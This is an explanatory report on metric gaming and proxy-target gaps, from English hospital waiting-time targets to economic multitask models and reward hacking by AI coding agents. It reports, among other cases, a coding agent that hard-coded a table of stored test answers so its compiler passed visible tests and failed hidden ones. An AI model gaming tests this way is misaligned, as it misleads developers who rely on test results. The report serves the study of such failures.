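# Detecting Metric Gaming: How the Amount and Physical Grounding of Measurement Affect the Gap Between Proxy and Target

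## Proxies, targets and how optimisation separates them

A proxy metric is a number that stands in for something nobody can measure completely. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, firms use quarterly returns as one for long-run value, and AI developers use automatic scores as one for useful answers. When rewards depend on the number, people and algorithms find ways to raise it, but only some of those ways also improve what it stands for.

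Emergency care in England in the early 2000s is a well-documented case. From 2001 the government published "star ratings" of hospital organisations, and managers of those rated poorly risked public shaming or dismissal. One measure was the share of patients who spent less than four hours in an accident and emergency (A&E) department. The reported share who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent between April and June 2004. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of how some hospitals achieved this. They drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which the government measured waits. They also kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff felt confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed ambulances for other seriously ill people. Officially, 96 per cent of patients were seen within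 four hours in 2004/05, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported that experience.

Gaming may not explain all of that 19-point difference. Patients misremember, and some hospitals' recording systems were over ten years old. Part of the improvement was real, since the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

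The *target* is what the people who set a metric want, in this case prompt and good emergency care. The *proxy* is the measured quantity that they reward in its place, here the percentage of patients under four hours. (The health service calls the four-hour figure the target, and much of the literature uses the word the same way.) An *optimiser* is anything that pushes a proxy up, such as a person, firm, government or training algorithm. The *proxy-target gap* is the difference between apparent performance, as measured by the proxy, and actual performance on the target. *Metric gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve the target, whether or not anyone intends it. This definition is wider than Bevan and Hood's "reactive subversion", which presupposes somebody who reacts, because it also has to cover algorithms.

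A target is often hard to reward directly. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of French officials in Hanoi who wanted fewer rats and in 1902 paid a bounty, first for dead rats and then for rat tails. The officials had no means of running a continuous rat census, and a census would not have shown which rat catcher to pay. They also did not foresee that residents would start breeding rats for the tails. John and colleagues add that even a well-informed official who must choose consistently between options has to rank them, which puts many considerations on a single scale. Time and money are also limited. An exam has room for only so many questions, as *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* observes, and a journal has to accept or reject a study before anyone knows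 whether it will replicate.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and their relatives

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the problem its best-known name in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had been trying to control inflation by steering the money supply. The blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces what appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry on the episode. According to the entry, each country tended to pick the measure of money with the steadiest past link to national income, and the links broke down most severely for the measures that countries had picked.

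The social scientist Donald Campbell had arrived at a similar idea, arguably earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect is more serious because it damages the target as well as the number. Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". That wording comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern about university audits, cited in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship. Strathern's "target" is the rewarded number, which this report calls the proxy.

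Several disciplines study the same problem under different names. Economists write about how agents respond to the incentives that principals set, and about the Lucas critique, the point that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Statisticians study a close relative, overfitting, in which a model matches the quirks of its data and then fails on new cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of the law. John and colleagues propose "proxy failure" as a name for the whole family. They argue that the pressure towards it arises when the proxy has consequences for those it measures and there are also many ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. Even under this pressure, a proxy can keep tracking the goal if it has a direct causal tie to the goal or if its users suffer when it fails.

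Machine learning researchers usually call metric gaming by an AI system *reward hacking*, whether it happens in training or while the system is working on a task. *Reinforcement learning* is a training method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. A *reward model* is a second AI model that supplies such a reward by predicting how highly people would rate an output. It is therefore a proxy for human judgement, which is itself a proxy for quality.

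### Four routes to a gap

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation can separate a proxy from its target. They often operate together. The distinction matters for measurement because fixing one mechanism can leave the others in place.

The *regressional* route needs nothing except an imperfect proxy and a preference for high scores. Height goes with skill at basketball, yet the tallest players are unlikely to be the best ones. Manheim and Garrabrant express this in the simplest available model:

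proxy = target + error

The error is random and, in the plainest version, averages zero. Take five hospitals with invented figures.

| Hospital | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −4 | 66 |
| B | 66 | +9 | 75 |
| C | 62 | +1 | 63 |
| D | 58 | −6 | 52 |
| E | 54 | 0 | 54 |

The errors sum to zero, so the scores are right on average. But the top score is 9 points too high and belongs to a hospital that is not the best one, because choosing the highest score favours hospitals whose errors happen to raise their scores as well as those with high quality.

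If quality and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent of each other, the size of the effect has an exact form:

expected target = average + k × (score − average)

Here k is the variance of the target divided by the sum of the two variances, where variance is the square of the usual spread. When the error has the same spread as the target, k is one half, and a hospital that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. When the error has half the target's spread, k rises to 0.8 and the same hospital is about 16 points better. The gap widens as scores climb, but a higher score still predicts a better hospital. (That reassurance depends on extreme errors being rare, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows.)

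Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest of the four to overcome. Both can be true, because someone who knows how noisy the scores are can lower all the high ones by the right amount but cannot tell from the scores alone which hospital got lucky. This effect may explain some of the collapse that Goodhart noticed, since a central bank that picks the money measure with the steadiest record is partly picking a lucky record.

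In the *extremal* route, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where nobody has checked the link between proxy and target. A wind gauge may read too low above its design speed, so the worst storms produce similar readings. In other cases the instrument works but the formula is wrong, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a relationship that curves outside the observed range. *Embedded Agency* rates this failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt. The marking-down rule above doesn't protect against it, since its k comes from ordinary conditions.

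In the *causal* route, the people in charge break the link between proxy and target by acting on the system. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks on two tests, and the marks are then a weaker measure of whatever else the two tests had in common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of heavy training against a reward model, gives an AI example. Suppose that informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to score length, and training against it yields longer answers that are no better, even though nobody has cheated or been mistaken about the original correlation.

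The *adversarial* route requires a second party with its own aims. The standard example is a bounty on cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed them. The Hanoi rat tails are a better-documented example, and the ambulance queues also belong here. Unlike in the other routes, the second party searches for weaknesses in the metric, so past data can show no problem until someone finds one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial effects on the ground that the models of 2022 were too weak to produce them, and warned that its results might stop holding once models became capable enough.

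### Error, inability and gaming

Suppose three hospitals each report a score of 95 but deserve an 80. Each has a proxy-target gap of 15 points, though the causes can differ completely.

One hospital may have been lucky, which is common when numbers are small. Bevan and Hood put surgical death rates at about 2 per cent, so a surgeon who performs a hundred operations a year expects two deaths. A third death would raise the recorded rate by half without any change in skill.

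Another organisation may simply be bad at something the score leaves out. In the 1990s the Bristol Royal Infirmary had very high death rates in children's heart surgery. It made no attempt to hide them, and the official inquiry found no one who "wilfully harmed patients". Bevan and Hood class the hospital as an "honest trier". They also note that the failure would not have damaged its star rating, because the rating gave such deaths little or no weight.

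The last hospital may be gaming its metric. In British general practice, for example, a rule said that doctors should see patients within 48 hours, and many local health bodies met it by refusing to book appointments any further ahead than that.

A single published score is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but their effects differ when circumstances change. Repeating the measurement reduces the effect of luck. Inability persists whether or not anyone rewards the score, whereas gaming depends on the reward and tends to cluster around the threshold or the measured week. This clustering revealed gaming at some ambulance services, which had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times increase. The health inspectorate found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" their times,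 and the altered records showed a spike at eight minutes and missing calls just after it. Neither luck nor slow driving would produce that pattern. A&E waits showed a smaller peak at four hours, which is weaker evidence of gaming because staff who hurry to treat patients before the limit would also produce a peak.

Without checks of this kind, the people who set a metric are largely guessing whether good figures reflect good performance. Bevan and Hood list four situations that look the same when reported figures meet the standard: all is well; unmeasured work has suffered for the sake of measured work; staff have met the standard as written but defeated its purpose; or staff have missed the standard and altered the data. In the studies they review, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations showed signs of gaming, but nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true share is unknown.

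The four-hour standard is still in use and still hard to interpret. Wilkinson (2026), in *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised*, reports a National Audit Office review which found that four-hour performance had gradually improved in recent years while the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since Covid. The four-hour percentage counts a five-hour wait and a fifteen-hour wait as the same failure, so the two figures could diverge even if every hospital behaved honestly, and the divergence does not prove gaming.

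### What "more measurement" can mean

The natural response to a gap between proxy and target is to measure more, which can mean measuring more aspects, repeating measurements more often, or measuring at more times and places. *Measurement density* describes how much people measure in these ways, though it is not an established term.

Measuring more aspects of the target raises *coverage*, the share of its aspects that the proxy measures. One English hospital met its waiting-time standard for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the standard did not count, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Measuring follow-up waits as well would have covered this harm. Repeating the same measurement, for instance by surveying more patients, reduces chance error, but more surveys about waits for first appointments would not have detected the follow-up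 delays. Spreading readings over other times and places addresses behaviour that depends on the schedule or location, such as bringing in extra staff for the measured week or making ambulances queue outside the door.

Measurement can also be improved without adding readings, by strengthening the physical grounding of each one. *Physical grounding* is how directly the physical state causes the reading, and so how hard it is to change the reading without changing the state. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives an example from nutrition research, where scientists often ask people what they ate. The answers are inaccurate and easy to falsify. Measuring the food itself, or the micronutrients in a person's body, removes steps between what the person ate and the reading. The ambulance figures were weakly grounded because staff decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and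 the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent in some services to over 50 per cent in others.

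## How many aspects of the target are measured

The English hospital met its standard for new eye patients by cancelling follow-ups, which freed more of its limited appointments for new patients. It did not have to falsify anything. Economists study this as a multitask problem, in which rewarding the measured parts of a job affects the unmeasured parts. Measuring every aspect of the target removes the distortion, but under some conditions the first few measurements make it worse.

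### Effort moves towards the measured tasks

The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which begins with a dispute over whether American schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills tested. Economic models with only one task could not represent the opponents' argument.

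In the model, a *principal* wants work done and pays an *agent*, who is the optimiser here, to do it. The agent divides effort among several tasks. The principal sees a noisy signal of some tasks and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with the signals. Suppose that task 1 (basic skills) has a signal and task 2 (thinking skills) has none. If the agent does some of both and doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate for task 1 is

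bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the principal of slightly more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder the agent finds task 2 after doing more of task 1, and C₂₂ is how quickly task 2 gets harder as the agent does more of it. The right bonus for task 1, which is measured, depends on how it interacts with task 2, which is not. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than task 1 alone would justify, possibly zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

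Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case is a builder who remodels a home. The owner can easily check punctuality, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without some of that unmeasured care, and that the builder will willingly work a certain number of hours for a flat fee. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then moves all the builder's hours into speed, so the best contract has no bonus. The shift is total because, bonus aside, this builder is indifferent to how the hours are divided between speed and care. Most real shifts would be partial. The result also depends on the builder's willingness to work for a flat fee, since a builder who worked only for bonuses would do nothing without one.

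Some evidence from business fits the theory. In fast food, franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchisee owns the long-run value of the business and will look after it. A salaried manager doesn't own that value, and a large sales bonus would draw the manager's attention away from it. The theory can explain this pattern, but the pattern is not a test of the theory against rival explanations.

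An employer can also reduce the problem without measuring anything more. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one person's job and the rest into another's, so that a strong bonus for the first job doesn't draw effort away from the other tasks. In Chaigneau's (2026) model, firms do best by hiring managers who are biased towards the poorly measured aspects, because such managers will not neglect them even when large bonuses reward the others. This could explain why some firms with public environmental and social commitments appoint chief executives who care about those commitments but tie little of their pay to them.

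### Distortion as an angle

Feltham and Xie extended the theory in 1994 to jobs with several performance measures. Their model describes a measure by how strongly it responds to each task. For example, a factory might value quantity and quality equally, written (1, 1). A count of finished items responds only to quantity, (1, 0). An index of repeat orders responds to both, but twice as strongly to quality, (1, 2). Neither matches what the factory values, but half of one plus half of the other is (1, 1). A new measure can therefore be useful even if it is a poor guide by itself, as long as it responds to a different mix of tasks than the existing measures do. If it costs nothing to collect, it can't do harm, because the factory can give it no weight in anyone's pay.

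Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, reduces a performance measure to two properties. Risk comes from noise. Distortion is the mismatch between what the measure responds to and what the principal values, and it has a geometric form. Treat the two lists of numbers as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (d₁y₁ + d₂y₂ + …) / (length of d × length of y)

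Here d lists what each task is worth, and y lists how strongly the measure responds to it. The length of each is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the measure responds to each task in proportion to its worth. The cosine is 0.71 for the count of finished items and 0.95 for the index of repeat orders.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the best bonus on a measure achieves a share of the greatest possible surplus (value minus the cost of effort) equal to the cosine squared. This assumes that the agent works only for reward, doesn't mind risk, and finds each task harder in proportion to how much of it they have already done. The share is 50 per cent for the count of finished items and 90 per cent for the index of repeat orders.

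The angle can mislead when tasks affect each other. In Budde's example, the principal values only task 1, but doing some of task 2 makes task 1 easier. A measure that responds equally to both tasks has a squared cosine of only 0.5, yet it achieves 75 per cent of the best surplus because the ideal plan also includes some of task 2. The relevant comparison is between the effort a measure produces and the best effort.

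### Wang and Huang's theorem

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. They argue that reward hacking is a structural result of incomplete evaluation and not a bug that developers can fix. Four of their assumptions are hard to dispute. Quality has more than one aspect, the evaluation covers fewer aspects than there are, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. (A fifth, about tools, comes in later.)

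The proof also needs a stronger assumption about behaviour. The agent must divide its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the aspects, with diminishing returns to effort on each. The effective weights are

measured aspect: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

unmeasured aspect: (1 − λ) × w

where w is what the aspect is worth to the developer and r is the reward that the evaluation attaches to it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to aims that the agent has absorbed in training. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

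Wang and Huang then prove that unmeasured aspects get less effort than they would in the best allocation. The ratio of an aspect's effective weight to its true worth is 1 − λ for every unmeasured aspect and larger for every measured one. The agent balances its weighted returns across all aspects, so if an unmeasured aspect got more than its best amount of effort, every other aspect would too, which a fixed budget makes impossible. The argument is sound, and they acknowledge that it is a special case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result.

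Their new contribution is using the same ratio, effective weight divided by true worth, as a *distortion index*. An employer cannot observe a worker's thinking, but AI developers can often calculate how a reward model's score responds to each aspect of an answer, so they could rank the aspects by risk before releasing a system. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a pleasant wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, the reward model will overweight users' satisfaction. The index will then be higher for satisfaction than for accuracy, which predicts flattery.

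### A worked example with four aspects

A small example shows how much value an optimiser loses at each level of coverage. A job has four equally valuable aspects, and the optimiser has 100 units of effort. The output on each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it. Spending 25 units on each aspect produces the most value, with an output of 5 per aspect and 20 in total. If λ is 0.9 and the reward for a measured aspect equals its worth, measured aspects have a weight of 1 and unmeasured ones have a weight of 0.1.

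With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so a measured aspect gets 100 times as much effort as an unmeasured one.

| Aspects measured | Effort on each measured aspect | Effort on each unmeasured aspect | Total value | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 | 20 | 100% |
| 1 | 97.1 | 0.97 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 2 | 49.5 | 0.50 | 15.5 | 77% |
| 3 | 33.2 | 0.33 | 17.9 | 89% |
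| 4 | 25 | – | 20 | 100% |

The last column is Baker's cosine between the true weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and the effective weights. With one measured aspect, it is 1.3 / (2 × √1.03), or 0.64. The cosine is not squared here because the total effort is fixed and only the way it is divided can go wrong.

Measuring one aspect reduces the value by more than a third. Without any measurement, all four weights are 0.1, so the optimiser splits its effort evenly. The first measurement makes that split uneven, yet anyone watching only the proxy would see it rise from 5 to 9.9. The next three measurements recover the loss in steps of roughly 13, 12 and 11 percentage points.

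The same calculation works for any number of equally valuable aspects. If unmeasured aspects have weight m and measured ones have weight 1, value is lowest when the measured share of aspects is

worst coverage = m / (1 + m)

and at that point the optimiser achieves 2√m / (1 + m) of the best value. For m = 0.1, the worst coverage is about 9 per cent and the optimiser achieves 57 per cent. For m = 0.5, the worst coverage is a third, but even there it achieves 94 per cent. An optimiser that already gives reasonable weight to the unmeasured aspects does little damage at any level of coverage, which is why Chaigneau's firms care so much about whom they hire.

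With a fixed budget, an aspect's share of effort depends on how its index compares with the others. So Wang and Huang are wrong that a measured aspect gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. Suppose that only one of the four aspects in the example has a reward, and that the reward is 0.9 instead of 1. That aspect's index is 0.91 and the others are at 0.1, so it gets more than 96 of the 100 units, though by their rule it should get too little. The index still ranks equally valuable aspects correctly.

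### Does coverage collapse as agents gain tools?

Wang and Huang's boldest claim concerns agents with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Pairs of tools can add more, such as whether the agent properly feeds the results of a search into a piece of code. With T tools, they assume that the number of aspects is at least

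T + α × T(T − 1)/2

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. The second term grows with the square of T. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, coverage falls towards zero.

The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on α staying constant as tools are added. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the number of aspects grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools, and an evaluation budget that grows at the same rate can keep up.

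Wang and Huang then conclude that the distortion gets worse without limit. They base this on the "monotonicity of distortion", meaning that distortion always rises as coverage falls, which they attribute to their first theorem. But that theorem compares an agent under incomplete evaluation with the best allocation, not one level of coverage with another. The four-aspect example also contradicts the general claim, since value is higher with no aspects measured than with one.

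The table below applies the example's weights to agents with more and more tools. Every pair of tools interacts, all aspects are equally valuable, and the developer evaluates five aspects per tool.

| Tools | Aspects | Coverage | Share of best value, fixed reward per aspect | Share of best value, fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| 20 | 210 | 48% | 76% | 73% |
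| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 58% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 77% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 0.1% | 96% | 4% |

With a fixed reward per aspect, the agent's results get worse until coverage is down to about 9 per cent. They recover as coverage falls further, because the rewarded aspects become too small a part of the job to absorb most of the effort. In the last column, the measured aspects share a constant total reward, so each one carries a larger reward as coverage falls, and the claim is true. This second case may be closer to AI training, since a developer can keep a score on the same scale however few checks feed into it. Wang and Huang may therefore be right about the danger, but their claim depends on an assumption about rewards that they do not state.

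They also consider whether one overall judgement of an agent's work could avoid the problem, and argue that it couldn't because a single score has only one dimension and so covers only one aspect. This confuses the number of scores with the number of aspects that affect them. The reward in their own model is already a single weighted sum, and a single score that responds to every aspect in the right proportions has no distortion, though such a score is hard to build in practice.

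Wang and Huang report no experiments. They propose giving one AI model progressively larger sets of tools and checking the aspects that its evaluation leaves out. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start to degrade the evaluation. Experiments that vary the number of software tests for coding agents come closer to testing coverage itself.

### When effort depends on reward

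These calculations all hold total effort fixed. That suits an AI system with a set computing budget, but many people work harder when rewarded, and then the early loss can disappear.

In Budde's simpler model, the agent decides separately how much effort to put into each aspect, so effort on one no longer takes anything from the others. Every added measurement helps, including the first. An agent who works only for reward achieves 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the best surplus as the number of measured aspects rises from none to four. If the agent also gives each unmeasured aspect a weight of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the figures are 19, 39, 60, 80 and 100 per cent.

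The effect of a first measurement therefore depends on what would have happened without it. A conscientious professional who already works a full day has little extra effort to give, so measuring one part of the job can draw effort away from the rest. Someone who was doing very little can work harder on the measured part without neglecting other work they had been doing. Most jobs are probably a mixture, which may be why the four-hour standard in English emergency care produced both real improvement and gaming.

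### When a partial proxy leaves things worse than before

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an optimiser will push true value down without limit, rather than improve on the starting point but fall short of the best result.

In their model, the world has several attributes that people care about, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The optimiser's reward depends on only some of these attributes. For example, the designers of a system that recommends online content might care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. Each attribute takes effort equal to the square of its level, and total effort is capped at 100, as in the four-aspect example. As the system optimises, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls.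 If the proxy is the sum of the two rewarded attributes, they end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20. This is lower than the total of 16 the system would have had if it started at levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7.

Their first theorem shows that if the optimiser settles, every unmeasured attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, so it would not have settled. The theorem assumes that the optimiser gives unmeasured attributes no weight. Even the weight of 0.1 in the earlier example would stop it from lowering them all the way to the minimum.

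Whether that final state is a disaster depends on how low the minimum is. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If neither good can go below zero, optimisation ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises by only 0.07, to 4.32, and true value drops to about −5.7. A lower minimum would reduce true value further.

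Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem states when such unlimited losses are possible. The main condition is *compactness*, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or undesirable. When it holds, optimising any partial proxy pushes true value below any given level if the minimum of some unmeasured attribute is low enough. The condition can fail when trade-offs happen at a constant rate. For example, if the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y, the optimiser moves everything into y, which also maximises true value.

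Neth has two objections to compactness. First, it is too weak to guarantee that anything gets worse. If the example with a minimum of zero starts with both goods at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases. Second, the condition is too strong because it excludes any scale of value that has a lowest possible level. Converting x + y into a score between 0 and 1 leaves the ranking of all states unchanged, and the proxy leads to the same poor result, yet compactness no longer holds.

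Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best achievable state, at least one unmeasured attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were.

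Both conclusions follow almost immediately from the first theorem, and Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. But people can check Actual Balance in a real case without putting numbers on value. For example, they can ask whether the eye hospital would be worse than it is now if it stopped follow-up appointments altogether, however quickly it saw new patients. If it would be, then pursuing a proxy that ignores follow-ups far enough will eventually do harm, though the result does not establish how soon.

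Better coverage also takes resources, which Neth compares with the *ideal proxy loss*, the best achievable value minus the value the proxy leads to. In the example with a minimum of zero, the best plan is worth 6.64 and the proxy leads to 4.25, so finding a way to measure and reward both goods is worth up to 2.4 units.

Covering every aspect at once may not be necessary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given compactness and some conditions on how value and resource use depend on the attributes, a principal can reach the best result by rewarding two attributes at a time. At regular intervals, the principal works out how much true value each attribute would add per unit of resources, then rewards the attributes that would add the most and the least while the optimiser holds the rest constant. In the content example, the scarcest attribute would add the most, so the principal rewards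 neglected attributes in turn.

Neth replies that this requires the principal to be able to measure every attribute and to know how much each one matters at the time. Anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The objection is decisive for aspects that nobody can measure, but it has less force where people could measure any one aspect but not all of them continuously, as with an inspectorate that chooses what to audit each year. It is also difficult to hold the other attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a version without that requirement, but it guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often reviews take place.

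## Adding tests for AI coding agents

Software is a good place to vary coverage deliberately. When a developer asks an AI agent to write a program, the usual proxy for a working program is a *test suite*, a set of checks that each run the program on some input and compare the output with the right answer. Researchers can add tests without changing the job, which is much harder to do in a hospital. They can also write a second suite, hide it from the agent and use it to represent the target. This suite is a *held-out measurement*, one that the optimiser neither sees nor earns reward from. It is also incomplete, but it lets researchers estimate the proxy-target gap.

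A small test suite can pass many incorrect programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised the average number of tests per problem in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, from 9.6 to 764. Pass rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent, depending on how many attempts each model got, and two open models overtook ChatGPT. In one problem, ChatGPT had to return the shared elements of two lists in sorted order. Its program sorted them but then converted the result to a data type that does not preserve order, and none of the original tests exposed the mistake.

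A selection averaging 16 tests per problem was almost as effective as the full 764, so most of the tests were redundant, and the choice of cases mattered more than their number. But these models wrote their programs without running the tests, so the study does not show what happens when an agent works to pass them.

### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied coding agents that can run visible tests and revise their programs repeatedly. In each of the benchmark's 30 tasks, an agent has to build a complete system from a written specification. The smallest system is a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest is an operating system kernel, at about 110,000.

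The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query. The hidden tests are meant to add nothing that the specification does not already require, and a reference program passes both suites. The measure is simple:

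gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests differed widely. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between the two scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models involved, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

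The gap also grew with task size, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the length of the reference program. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points over the benchmark's whole range. However, the trend accounts for only 21% of the variation (R² = 0.21), so length poorly predicts the gap on any single task. Programming language may also contribute to the trend, since most of the short tasks are in Python and nearly all the long ones are in C.

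Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that possible interactions between features multiply much faster than tests do. The benchmark's make-up gives this some support. Tasks under 10,000 lines average 53 visible tests and tasks over 25,000 lines average 54, so the number of tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to about one. Lower test coverage may therefore explain part of the trend with size.

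The most blatant failure involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

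Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run compared versions by their visible scores, so it selected the table instead. The model and the search program together acted as the optimiser, and such a search can select an exploit as the final result even if the model produces it only occasionally.

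Longer searches did not reliably narrow the gap. In an earlier study of code for graphics chips, which Zhao and colleagues append to their paper, the visible success rate exceeded the real success rate by 26 points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100.

### What happened when agents saw more tests

Zhao and colleagues also tested directly whether better coverage helps. They kept the hidden suite the same and compared three visible suites: the usual tests of single features, those tests plus some that combine features, and a fuller suite with combinations about as hard as those in the hidden suite.

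Adding combination tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler task. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help an agent that is able to handle the combinations but lacks the signal to do so, and can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right. They suggest that the larger compiler suite placed conflicting requirements on closely interdependent parts of the program.

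Neither of the two large changes is strong evidence by itself. The database has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points and the improvement amounts to about three tests. The compiler has 299, but its results vary widely from run to run. Under one search method, gaps ranged from 0 to 99 points with a median of 55, so chance could account for a change of 25.

The gap is also an awkward measure for this experiment because changing the visible suite can change both the visible and the hidden score. Suppose a program passes all of the original visible tests and 65 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 35 points. If the same program passes only 80 per cent of a harder visible suite, the gap shrinks to 15 points. The hidden score alone is a better measure of whether the software improved.

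A later experiment with newer models found a modest benefit from visible tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) asked agents for a series of changes to the same software and compared runs in which they could and couldn't see the tests for behaviour that had to keep working. Tests for the newly requested behaviour stayed hidden in both. Seeing the older tests raised pass rates by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the benefit was that agents broke fewer things that already worked. But the tests also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on, which can raise a score without making the software more useful.

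### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. The table of stored answers clearly qualifies, since it raised the proxy without improving the target. Most of their other cases are less clear. They inspected a range of programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had built each feature separately. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. That program is partly useful, and the agent that wrote it may have been unable to do better. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also suggests inability.

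Zhao and colleagues' case study strengthens the objection. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers used a different test suite of over 900 C programs, not SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Zhao and colleagues present this as reward hacking under human guidance, but nobody had optimised the compiler against the visible tests, so gaming them cannot explain the gap.

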